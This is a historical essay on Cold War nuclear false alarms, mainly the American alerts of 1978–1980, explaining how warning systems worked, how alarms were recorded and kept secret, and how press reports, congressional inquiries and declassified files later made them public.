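# How Cold War nuclear false alarms became public, and how many may still be unknown

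## How missile warnings were raised, recorded and kept secret

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built an early-warning system, a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts meant to detect a missile attack before the missiles landed. Both systems sometimes produced false alarms, warning of an attack when none was under way. Four of these false alarms are well known.

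- November 1979: simulated data showing a mass Soviet attack appeared on live American warning displays.
- June 1980: a faulty chip in Colorado twice sent American command posts false counts of incoming missiles.
- September 1983: the Soviet satellite system reported several missile launches from the United States.
- January 1995: a scientific rocket launched from Norway set off Russia's warning system.

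Each of these false alarms became public by a different route, from press leaks to a president's own announcement. The number of other alarms is much harder to establish, because the evidence depends on what duty officers wrote down at the time and what governments later released.

### From sensor to conference call

After the June 1980 alarms, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described how a warning travelled. Infrared satellites normally gave the first warning by detecting the heat of a burning rocket motor, and the system compared that signal with the signatures of earlier Soviet launches. The Pave Paws ground radars would then pick up missiles fired from submarines off the east or west coast within minutes of launch, and a chain of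 northern radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, would pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes later. An intercontinental missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, but one fired from a submarine could arrive sooner.

Four command posts used the data. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that assessed whether North America was under attack, worked inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had its post in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center (NMCC) was in the Pentagon, with an alternate in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws fed all four posts directly. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. Officers at SAC and the NMCC therefore had two displays to compare for a submarine attack, one straight from the sensors and one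 from NORAD.

NORAD's computers had three main parts, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. One handled all incoming and outgoing messages, another processed and displayed the warning data, and the third tracked man-made objects in orbit. GAO thought the message-handling part was the most critical, since everything else depended on it. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other posts to show that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Until the summer of 1980, NORAD's crews had no display of what their own equipment was transmitting, so officers at SAC could see missiles on their screens when the crews in Colorado saw none.

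When the data looked threatening, or merely ambiguous, the posts held a conference call. There were three formal levels:

- In a missile display conference, duty officers evaluated the data. It ended when NORAD's commander judged that a threat to North America was present or absent.
- A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces, for example by readying an airborne command post for take-off.
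- A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Nobody had ever convened one when Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980.

Officers held well over a thousand missile display conferences, the lowest level of conference, in 1979, and most were routine. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer's account, NORAD's director usually contacted the sensor sites while the NMCC opened the call. The director then told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America.

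The three levels in the Senate report were not the only kinds of conference call. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) is a memorandum to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, from his military assistant, William Odom. It describes a threat assessment call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, after a west coast radar had reported a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon. The NMCC's duty officer considered raising the call to a "NUCFLASH" conference, which would have added Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) lists the NUCFLASH and missile attack conferences as separate calls.

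Official papers also sometimes disagree about how high an alarm went. GAO listed 6 June 1980 among the threat assessment conferences. Hart and Goldwater did not, and a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), put the alarm below that level. The memorandum is probably more reliable because it was written the same day, but anyone who counts alarms by conference level has to resolve such conflicts case by case.

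### The two-sensor rule and the causes of false alarms

The central safeguard, which engineers called "dual phenomenology", was to check a warning against two sensors that relied on different physics. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radars detect solid objects. A heat source other than a missile may trigger a satellite warning but should not produce a radar track, and if falling space junk triggers a radar warning, no satellite will have detected a rocket motor burning. According to the 1985 Air Force account, no significant action normally followed a satellite sighting until another source had verified it, except when a single source provided early and substantial evidence.

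Odom's memorandum shows how much weight officers put on corroboration. The radar operators had reported "high confidence" in the track, but officers discounted it because no second radar confirmed it and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom added that a few weeks earlier another radar, PARCS, had also reported a track with high confidence. That radar was working correctly, but it was tracking an object in a decaying orbit.

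Falling debris was one of several causes of false warnings, and natural signals were another. Hart and Goldwater noted that phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground could resemble a missile's infrared signature, and that operators could not turn the sensitivity down without risking a missed launch. Natural signals affected radars too. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, recounts the episode.

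Real missiles could also cause a false alarm. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training. Early in a flight, the warning system could only project a range of possible impact points, called a threat fan. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that one missile's fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, which was enough to prompt a threat assessment conference.

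The remaining causes were inside the warning system. In November 1979 test data reached the live displays. In June 1980 a failing circuit in NORAD's communications equipment replaced some zeros in the filler messages with twos. GAO judged these failures preventable but expected mistaken readings of real objects to recur, because no design could cover every exception.

Warnings were recorded differently depending on whether their cause was outside or inside the system. When a sensor picked up something real, officers held a conference, which was counted. Hart and Goldwater found that faults in the computers and communications equipment produced false data "with some frequency", but that nobody had kept records of these incidents before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen thought they might happen two or three times a year.

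Some of those faults were recorded elsewhere. On 21 June 1978 a computer mistake at PARCS led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. The incident was recorded because Brzezinski asked for a short note about it, which Odom (1978) supplied in *Daily Report Item*. In a 1979 memorandum, Odom called the threat assessment conference the lowest warning level at which the NMCC alerted him. White House files are therefore worth searching for alarms that reached this second level, but are unlikely to record those that stayed below it.

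### The Soviet chain

Soviet planners also wanted two layers of sensors based on different physical principles. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traces the design to 1972. The satellites sent their images to a control station, Serpukhov-15, about 70 km from Moscow. From there an alarm went to the command centre of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces, then to the General Staff, whose duty officer could open a conference call with the political leadership. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that officers at the intermediate centres may have had to confirm an alarm before it moved on, but that the most serious category, "a massive launch", may have gone up automatically. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig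 edited, adds that a formal "missile attack" signal required radar confirmation of what the satellites had detected. According to the chapter's notes, there is almost no information about the Russian command system, and the description rests on a few unclassified publications.

### How records stayed secret and how they come out

American officials classified most papers about warning failures as Secret or Top Secret. Hart and Goldwater's public inquiry produced a classified version of its report as well as the printed one. Classified papers usually carried a date for review, but they were not always released by then. Odom marked the October 1979 memorandum Top Secret, and Brzezinski extended its classification, with review set for October 1999. Its release stamp is dated November 2013. The National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington, posted records of the episode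 in March 2022.

Researchers can seek such papers in several ways, the best known of which is the Freedom of Information Act. It lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but the agency can withhold information that is still properly classified. Results vary widely. The State Department released its cables on the 1979 alarm. The Defense Department released a memorandum of 7 June 1980 from the Secretary of Defense to Carter, but blacked out so much that the National Security Archive called the cuts overzealous and reported an appeal. As of 2012, there was still no decision on whether to declassify NORAD's own report on the November 1979 alarm.

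Records of a false alarm may exist even when agencies say they don't. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning*, a page on a website that publishes government documents, describes a request for records about the alarm of 3 June 1980. Most of the agencies replied that no documents existed. The Defense Department then suggested trying the National Archives, which produced 24 pages nearly two years later and 14 more a year after that.

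In mandatory declassification review, a requester identifies a particular classified document and asks the agency to decide again whether it still needs protection. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal, eventually to a panel drawn from several agencies. Appeals can succeed decades after a document was written. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* reported that an appeals body had released a 109-page report from 1990 on Soviet fears of attack in 1983.

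Presidential libraries hold White House files, and every document in the National Security Archive's 2022 collection came from Carter's library. The State Department's historians publish selected papers in an official series, which included Odom's note on the Kuril launches. Scholars sometimes provide copies too. Scott Sagan of Stanford University, who wrote a history of nuclear accidents, gave the Archive several of the NORAD papers in its 2012 collection.

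Most of these routes favour alarms that somebody already knows about. It is close to impossible, for example, to request files on an alarm without knowing its date. Unknown alarms tend to come to light in documents that researchers wanted for other reasons. Researchers wanted the 7 June 1980 memorandum for what it said about the June alarms, but it also disclosed that there had been three false alerts in May and June. The public had not known about the extra one, on 28 May, for almost 32 years.

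### Four states of an alarm

At any given moment an alarm is in one of four states, depending on what record exists and how much of it is public.

| State | What exists | What outsiders can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | No lasting record | Nothing from files, though a witness may talk | Most NORAD equipment faults before June 1980 |
| Recorded but secret | A record that is classified, or open but unread | Nothing until someone releases or finds it | The PARCS computer mistake of June 1978, until 2013 |
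| Counted but not described | A public total without details | That something happened, and roughly what type of event it was | Most of the 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979 |
| Publicly described | An account open to anyone | Date, cause and response, in varying detail | The chip failure of June 1980 |

The first two rows make up the undercount, the gap between the alarms that occurred and those publicly known. Undisclosed alarms, which are recorded but secret or unread, can still come to light, but no archive will reveal the unrecorded ones. The third row's total of conferences includes meetings about real launches that officers quickly and correctly judged harmless, so it is not a count of false alarms.

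Alarms move between these states, sometimes in more than one step. The Senate report made the alarm of 3 October 1979 public just over a year later, in a single sentence about a radar and a rocket body close to re-entry. That sentence put the alarm in the last row. The detail most people would want to know, the duty officer's hesitation over a higher-level call, stayed secret for another 33 years. The disclosure lag is the time between an alarm and its first public account, so in this case it was about one year.

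For Soviet alarms, even the first two rows are hard to tell apart. Podvig calls documentary evidence on Soviet accidents "virtually nonexistent" and relies mostly on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews, though he judges them good enough to be fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. If those sources omit a lesser Soviet alarm, an outsider cannot tell whether a Moscow archive holds a file on it or nobody ever wrote one.

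## News reports and congressional inquiries: the American alerts of 1979 and 1980

Newspapers reported the American false alarms of 9 November 1979, 3 June 1980 and 6 June 1980 within days of each one. Congress and its auditors then investigated, and the Senate's report made public two more that the press had apparently missed. Officials supplied most of the information in both the news stories and the inquiries, so the early public record depended heavily on what they chose to disclose.

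### November 1979

The alarm of 9 November fell on a Friday. In a short statement dated that day, the Defense Department said that a NORAD computer had sent other commands a test tape simulating a missile attack, possibly because of a mechanical malfunction, and that NORAD had corrected the error within six minutes. Officials spoke to reporters on Saturday, and the New York Times story was written the same day. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, reproduces the story's opening in *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). The National Security Archive dates the first press reports to Sunday 11 November and notes that the Washington Post also ran a story.

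*Saturday November 10, 1979* (1979), an online digest of the Times's coverage, reports that ten jet interceptors took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, American missile bases went on a low-level alert, and officials treated the warning sceptically. The Archive says the alarm leaked. If so, officials confirmed it within about a day, since the Times credited its account to Defense Department officials.

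Most retellings get the best-known part of the story, the tape, wrong. According to press reports based on Pentagon briefings, a NORAD staff member had loaded a training tape into a computer by mistake. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became Secretary of Defense, repeated this in his 1996 memoir. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician inserts the tape. In UPI's 2019 version, a lieutenant colonel with access to the wrong machine "accidentally punched" in a war games tape.

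NORAD's investigators never established that anyone loaded the wrong tape, and there is no good evidence that anyone did. In March 1980 NORAD's commander sent the Air Force chief of staff the results of four months of testing (Hartinger 1980). The tests had failed to reproduce the fault in a device called the Message Generator Recorder, and Hartinger left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. According to the Archive, NORAD was using the attack simulation to test its computers when the data moved "inexplicably" into the live warning display. The Defense Department's statement of 9 November was more accurate than many accounts written decades later.

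The mistake has probably lasted because one person's slip is easy to understand and retell. Scott Sagan, the historian of nuclear accidents, had a less innocent explanation. According to the Archive's summary of his view, defence officials were reluctant to admit failings in their organisation and preferred to blame a cheap component or a person with the wrong tape.

The Times also reported that the warning was "deemed insufficiently urgent to warrant notifying top Government or military officials". This was misleading at best. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told Carter in a memorandum that the NMCC had called a threat assessment conference, the level that normally brought in the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the memorandum to Brzezinski on 21 November. The Archive also suggests that officials hid a phone call to Brzezinski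 from reporters, though Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, links that well-known call to the alarm of June 1980.

Brown's memorandum also contradicts the Times report that the missile bases were on a low-level alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for any American nuclear forces. He could draw on reports from the commands, but he also had reason to play the alarm down. The memorandum ended with points to stress if Congress, the media or allies asked questions, and the first was that the strategic nuclear forces had never been activated. The State Department later told allies the same thing, but the Pentagon helped to clear that message, so it is not independent confirmation.

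Brown also told Carter that the National Emergency Airborne Command Post (NEACP), a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had taken off. It flew from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington without the president or the Secretary of Defense. Brown listed its launch and the fighters' among the matters that needed correction. The digest of the Times story mentions the fighters but not this aircraft, and the Archive says some details of the response did not reach the public for months.

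Accounts differ on how long the alarm lasted. Brown said officers had conclusively judged the threat false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way eight minutes after the test data appeared.

### The Soviet reaction

The Soviet leadership probably learned of the alarm from American newspapers. The Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected it independently. Within days Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent Carter a secret message through Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington. Several later collections date its delivery to 14 November, but the 13th is more likely, because Secretary of State Vance (1979) told Carter in a report dated the 13th that Dobrynin had come "today".

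Brezhnev cited only "reports" as his source. He called a false signal of nuclear attack "fraught with a tremendous danger" and insisted that such errors be excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He also complained that, according to the reports, nobody had informed Carter, Brown or any other responsible official, which he wrote meant that the world could stand on the brink of a precipice without American leaders knowing. American officials had told reporters, presumably to reassure the public, that the alert was too minor to pass upward, but in Moscow this made the alarm look worse.

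Carter's advisers disagreed about how to reply. Odom thought the message was the start of a propaganda campaign. In a memorandum to Brzezinski, *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, he pointed out that the Soviet news agency TASS had taken the same line in a 15 November commentary. NATO was due to decide in December whether to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Odom wanted a sharp answer because he worried that Moscow would stir up public support for "a major investigation" and bring anti-nuclear groups onto the streets.

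Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, saw no need to reply. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside Odom's summary of that argument. In a State Department (1979) memorandum of 16 November, Shulman called the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff" and asked why it had to be "so gratuitously snotty". He argued that Washington would surely be concerned if it learned of a similar Soviet alarm that had sent a dozen planes into the air. He also noted that the procedures did not provide for telling the Secretary of State about an all-out attack.

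Shulman also wrote in the memorandum that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them was disturbing. Newspapers had by then reported only one recent alarm, so the remark is good evidence that officials knew of others. It does not show how many there were or how serious they were, because Shulman gave no number and may have had in mind the routine conferences that officers held over harmless launches.

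Press coverage also obliged Washington to brief its allies. On 14 November the Dutch defence ministry urgently asked for information because it expected a question in parliament the next day, and the Danish parliament raised the matter a week later. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a secret cable of 28 November, gave the other NATO governments the official account. It described the cause fairly accurately, as the mistaken transmission of part of a recorded test. It also attributed the fighters' take-off to "an alert prior to that time". Sagan objected that there had been no earlier alert, although the phrase may only mean that the fighters took off before the six minutes ended.

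The harder line prevailed on the reply to Moscow. On 4 December a State Department official well below Vance's rank handed it to a Soviet diplomat. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and said that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets answered that the reply was unsatisfactory and that their concern had been "profound and natural". The department had restricted Brezhnev's message to a handful of readers. The Archive published the exchange in 2012.

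### June 1980

The alarm of 3 June also took two days to become public. According to Borning (1987), false data appeared at SAC's headquarters near Omaha at 1.26 a.m. local time on Tuesday. On Thursday morning Carter read a fact sheet, which Brzezinski then passed to the Defense Department with two questions from the president (Brzezinski 1980). The Pentagon announced the alert the same day. On Friday 6 June the Washington Post published George C. Wilson's story, "Computer Errs, Warns of Soviet Attack on U.S."

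The Christian Science Monitor's *US computer goof alerts planes for Soviet 'attack'* (1980) also appeared that Friday. According to the Pentagon, the alert lasted three minutes, one plane took off from Hawaii, and some SAC aircraft stood ready with their engines running. A spokesman said the alert ended before the news could reach Carter or Brown.

The second alarm came that same afternoon, and the Pentagon disclosed it over the weekend. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*, officials said they had deliberately left the faulty computer running to find out what had gone wrong. They believed they now knew the cause but would not say. TASS, responding to the first alarm, said the world had been on the brink of nuclear war for several minutes. But General David Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the Soviets should take the alarms as a warning of how quickly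 the United States could respond. Stars and Stripes' *False alarms show Soviets U.S. is alert, Gen. Jones says* (1980) reported his comments, which he made in an interview in Heidelberg that Sunday.

The three-minute figure was misleading. On 7 June Brown told Carter in a memorandum that the 3 June incident had lasted about 30 minutes. The memorandum, the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), was released decades later. Podvig's reconstruction from declassified papers gives a similar length, with the first false display at 2.25 a.m. Washington time, a threat assessment conference from 2.49 to 2.57, and the end of SAC's alert at 2.58. On 6 June SAC took 17 minutes to stand down.

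The shorter figure probably measured how long officers took to recognise the data as false. In *False Missile Alerts*, a later memorandum to Carter, Brown (1980) put that time at two or three minutes. Officials elsewhere in the government apparently knew no more than the newspapers. On 10 June, in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the Secretary of State that each alarm had lasted about three minutes and that the State Department was asking the Pentagon to report such incidents to it directly in future.

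The Pentagon also did not mention that the NEACP had taxied into position for take-off before an officer told it to hold, although the fact sheet that Carter saw on 5 June recorded this. According to the Archive, New York Times reporters still did not know about it on 18 June, though they had learned things missing from a secret Defense Department summary. They reported that missile crews had gone on higher alert and that submarine crews had been told of the warning.

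SAC gave reporters a flattering account of its own part. On 17 June, a story in Stars and Stripes (1980) that drew on a SAC briefing said a team had needed 15 seconds to call up readings directly from the sensors and find nothing wrong. It said the threat had disappeared while bomber pilots were still running to their planes. Hart and Goldwater later established that the crews had received orders to start their engines, and had stayed in their aircraft after shutting the engines down.

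In mid-June Gerald Dinneen, an assistant secretary of defense, told reporters that a failed computer chip had caused the alerts, and on 18 June the Times ran the story under the headline "Missile Alerts Traced to 46¢ Item". But on 14 June Dinneen had privately told Brown that a task force suspected the chip but was not completely sure. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

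The chip explanation has held up better than the tape explanation. Engineers from Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip had caused the June events, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins. Podvig notes that a chip randomly writing the number 2 does not quite explain why a display on 6 June showed six missiles. The headline drew attention away from the design of NORAD's filler messages, without which a cheap part could not have produced a false warning of an attack.

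On 13 June, Brown suggested that Carter answer questions by emphasising that human safeguards would catch every false alert and that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action. Reporters had asked about a different danger, that Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule this out and could only hope that the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's.

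### Did visible movements give the alarms away?

One explanation for the quick disclosure is that the three alarms set aircraft moving. Ground crews, pilots and perhaps passers-by could see that something had happened, so the alarms could not realistically have been kept secret. This explanation fits the alarms of those months fairly well.

| Alarm | Known movements | First public account |
|---|---|---|
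| 3 October 1979 | None mentioned in the Senate report | Senate report, a year later |
| 9 November 1979 | Ten fighters and the NEACP took off | Newspapers, two days later |
| 15 March 1980 | None mentioned in the Senate report | Senate report, seven months later |
| 28 May 1980 | None | Declassified memorandum, almost 32 years later |
| 3 June 1980 | Bombers started engines, the NEACP taxied, a Pacific command aircraft took off | Pentagon announcement, two days later |
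| 6 June 1980 | Bombers started engines | Pentagon statements, within two days |

The October and March alarms both led to threat assessment conferences, as the November and 3 June alarms did. Odom described the call on 3 October as "chilling", according to the National Security Archive. Yet neither the October nor the March alarm seems to have reached the press, so the level of the conference is a poor guide to whether an alarm became public.

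The explanation has problems, though. The most conspicuous movement was the launch of a 747 near the capital in November, but the digest of the Times story does not mention it. The Times also missed the same aircraft's taxiing in June. Engine starts should have been hard to recognise as a response to an alarm because, as Brown told Carter, SAC crews frequently practised them. Brown also wrote that a few Soviet test launches might persist long enough for SAC to alert crews or start engines. If that had already happened, those movements had not produced headlines like the ones in June.

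The alarm of 6 June is a weak test in any case, because reporters were already writing about the first alarm and would have had good reason to ask about a second. No aircraft took off that day, though a White House memorandum written the same day records that some SAC crews started their engines and that the NEACP did not move.

Two other differences may matter as much as the aircraft. In November, NORAD's computers automatically sent the false attack to command centres across the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, where a great many people saw it. The cause was also unusual in November and June, when the warning system itself generated the false attack. In October and March, officers were assessing a real object in flight, which was their normal work. Six cases are too few to separate these explanations, and the published accounts do not identify who first tipped off a reporter.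 Visible aircraft movements probably helped the alerts become public, but they do not seem to have been sufficient, and it is unclear whether they were necessary.

Whichever explanation is right, news coverage over-represents alarms that set off a large response or reached many people. An alarm that a few officers settled among themselves would probably have stayed out of the papers.

### The Senate inquiry

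Senator Gary Hart of Colorado began asking questions before the June alarms. He visited NORAD after the November alarm, and the command sent Washington an account of the briefing on 20 December 1979. Hart asked why nobody had informed the president and the Secretary of Defense. The briefers replied that officers had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. Hart also asked why NORAD had allowed testing on the live computer. The briefers said NORAD had asked for a separate computer but had been turned down for lack of funds.

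The same account shows how much a visiting senator depended on the hosts for information. The briefers reported that they had avoided discussing the connection between NORAD's computers and the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS), the Pentagon's wider network of command computers. Whether that equipment was suitable later became a central issue for Congress's auditors.

The formal inquiry began on 20 June 1980, two days after the chip story, when John Stennis, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked Hart and Barry Goldwater to look into the recent false alerts. They concentrated on those of 3 and 6 June. Hart visited the NMCC and NORAD, while committee staff went to SAC and interviewed defence officials. The senators submitted their report on 9 October and asked the committee to print the unclassified version because of the "substantial interest" in the subject.

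The senators' account of 3 June was much fuller than anything in the press. SAC's duty controller telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles, and then ordered all alert crews to their aircraft, as standing instructions at the time required on any indication of attack. The Pacific Command aircraft that reporters had heard about took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The senators also described "an air of confusion" once officers knew that the data was false, and wondered whether crews could have handled a real attack if false data had preceded it.

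The senators accepted some of the military's explanations with little challenge. They wrote that the NMCC's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. Podvig considers this far too generous, since NORAD had already assessed the information as false about nine minutes earlier. Overall, the senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, and that in a real sense "the total system worked properly".

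The report's most important disclosures were almost incidental. To explain the conference system, Hart and Goldwater gave totals for the routine calls and listed all four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980. Two of the four were the alarms of 3 October and 15 March, which were not the subject of the inquiry and received only a sentence or two each. They became public because the senators included a complete list for one category, which a newspaper investigating a single event would have had trouble obtaining. The list began in 1979, however, so it missed the seven-minute conference of June 1978, and it covered only alarms that had reached the second level.

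The recommendations mostly concerned management. Four Air Force commands shared responsibility for the warning system, and Hart and Goldwater wanted one commander to control its resources. They also complained that NORAD had to buy computers under the same rules as the military's payroll offices, which guaranteed delays and obsolete equipment. None of the recommendations dealt with recording equipment faults or telling the public about future alarms.

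### The auditors and the House

GAO was already examining the warning system before the June alarms, and Hart and Goldwater's report used a diagram from a review GAO had completed in March 1980. GAO's report of May 1981 was more technical than theirs and more critical of the equipment. It addressed a subject that the briefers had avoided with Hart, concluding that the WWMCCS computers and software were not adequate for NORAD's needs and that the Pentagon should stop requiring NORAD to use them.

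GAO also assessed the repairs. It expected the separate site NORAD had built for developing and testing software to prevent a repeat of November 1979, and changes to the message format and better error checking to prevent alarms like those of June 1980. The public learned a good deal from these findings about why the known failures had happened, but little about how often others had occurred.

A subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations held hearings on NORAD's failures in the same month. The full committee oversaw the federal computer-purchasing law that Hart and Goldwater had criticised. Like the Senate inquiry, the hearings dealt with failures that were already public.

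None of these inquiries put the alarm of 28 May 1980 on the public record. It had lasted six seconds at SAC and led to no conference, so it would not have appeared in a list of conferences. But NORAD staff included it in a chronology covering 28 May, 3 June and 6 June, dated 21 July 1980, a month after Hart and Goldwater had started work. The senators' public report mentions only the two June alarms, though their classified version may have included the May one.

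## Declassified files: alarms that surfaced decades later

Outsiders know of at least five false alarms between 1978 and 1980 mainly because officials described them in secret papers that the government later released. None of the five appears in the Senate's list of threat assessment conferences, and none seems to have made the newspapers. Most were brief, and there is no sign that any put bomber crews on alert. The National Security Archive published many of the papers in 2012, 2020 and 2022.

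| Alarm | Cause | Document | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June 1978 | Computer mistake at the PARCS radar | Odom's memorandum of the same day | Declassified in November 2013 |
| About September 1979 | PARCS tracked a falling space object | A remark in Odom's memorandum of 3 October 1979 | Declassified in November 2013, posted in 2022 |
| 5 March 1980 | A radar under test treated a simulated target as real | Two Pentagon memoranda of 7 March 1980 | Unclear (marked for declassification in 1986) |
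| 6 March 1980 | A wrongly set switch sent out test data as real | The same two memoranda | Unclear (marked for declassification in 1986) |
| 28 May 1980 | Faulty communications equipment at NORAD | Brown's memorandum to Carter of 7 June 1980 | Heavily cut copy in 2012, fuller copy later |

### Two alarms from the PARCS radar

The first of these alarms, on 21 June 1978, lasted seven minutes. Odom told Brzezinski that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start, because PARCS was one of the last sensors in the warning sequence. Other sensors should have detected a real missile first.

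The last line of the memorandum matters most for counting alarms, because in it Odom called this the third threat assessment call of the year. That number does not match NORAD's own count, and the single released page does not give the dates or causes of the other two calls.

The evidence for the second PARCS alarm is even thinner, consisting of a few sentences in Odom's memorandum of 3 October 1979 about the false warning of a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Odom wrote that the PARCS track occurred "a few weeks ago", so the September date is an estimate. J-3, the operations staff of the Joint Chiefs, explained the track as a real object falling out of orbit.

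Officers probably settled the PARCS alarm in a missile display conference, since the Senate's list for 1979 does not include it. Odom may have heard of it only afterwards. The October call clearly unsettled him, and he mentioned the earlier track as part of the reason. Without the Oregon alarm, the White House might have no record of the PARCS one.

### Test data sent as real, March 1980

On 5 and 6 March 1980, four months after simulated data had caused the November alarm, test data twice reached NORAD as if it were real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains two accounts dated 7 March, one by William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the other a draft by the Joint Staff.

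The first event involved a new Pave Paws radar on the west coast that was not yet in service. After two successful simulation tests, the testers started another tape, and the radar's computer treated one simulated target as real. NORAD convened a missile display conference a minute later. Perry wrote that staff had immediately recognised the error.

The next day, NORAD, SAC and the NMCC were taking part in a test of the warning satellites when someone at a ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. The station sent out test data as real, and NORAD convened another missile display conference within four minutes.

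The two accounts differ on whose mistake this was. According to the Joint Staff's draft, the operator in Australia put the switch in the wrong position. Perry wrote that an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, had given the Australian station the wrong order. The draft is the only evidence that anyone disputed the cause, but a staff officer advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to shelve it, saying it added nothing to Perry's report and was badly written.

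Senior officials had already given assurances that such errors would not happen again. In the November memorandum that Odom forwarded, Brown told Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. The rule prohibited anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. On 14 March, eight days after the Australian error, Hartinger wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" were in place to prevent a repetition, but he did not mention the March events.

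In fairness to both men, advance warning did work on 6 March. The participants had 72 hours' notice and an open telephone line, so they knew at once what had happened, and no forces reacted. But the assurances could easily lead a reader to think that test data had stopped getting through.

Officers handled both events at the lowest level of conference. Hart and Goldwater published only totals for that level, so the public figures from 1980 could have included these alarms without anyone outside the government knowing what they were.

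### Six seconds in May

Details of the 28 May 1980 alarm came out in stages. The copy of Brown's memorandum to Carter that was public in 2012 gave almost none. The Archive filled some of the gap with a NORAD talking paper donated by Scott Sagan. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) described the May event as a small version of the 3 June alarm. SAC and the alternate command post had displayed different numbers of missiles at different times, while NORAD's own screens and the NMCC's had shown none.

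A fuller copy of the Defense Department memorandum includes the numbers. For six seconds SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars. At almost the same time, the alternate command post's display briefly showed 9,000. Brown wrote that officers took no alert actions because the missiles were displayed so briefly, but that NORAD started a technical investigation.

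That investigation evidently did not find the fault in time. All three alarms came from the same part of NORAD's equipment, which failed again six days after the May event, and this time bomber crews started their engines.

Stray 2s in place of zeros explain the count of 2,020 missiles at SAC, but they don't seem to explain the count of 9,000 at the alternate post.

Brown ended the memorandum by saying that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but had to pursue their repairs "with a minimum of publicity", because further incidents could weaken American confidence in the system or change how the Soviets saw it. By then the press was already covering the June alarms. No aircraft had moved in response to the May alarm and no reporters had picked it up, so officials could keep it quiet without effort.

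### New details about alarms already public

Released papers have also changed what outsiders know about alarms that the Senate report had described briefly, and the best example is the alarm on 3 October 1979. Odom called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and to wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The White House switchboard could have put President Carter on the line instantly, but Odom pointed out that he would have had only uncertain data, on which nobody could have decided confidently.

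Two days later the cause was still unknown. There was no evidence that the radar, an old one at Mount Hebo in Oregon, had malfunctioned. Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a falling Soviet space object was a possible explanation, but that further investigation had made it look less probable. The radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. Odom expected that officials might remain "indefinitely uncertain" about the cause.

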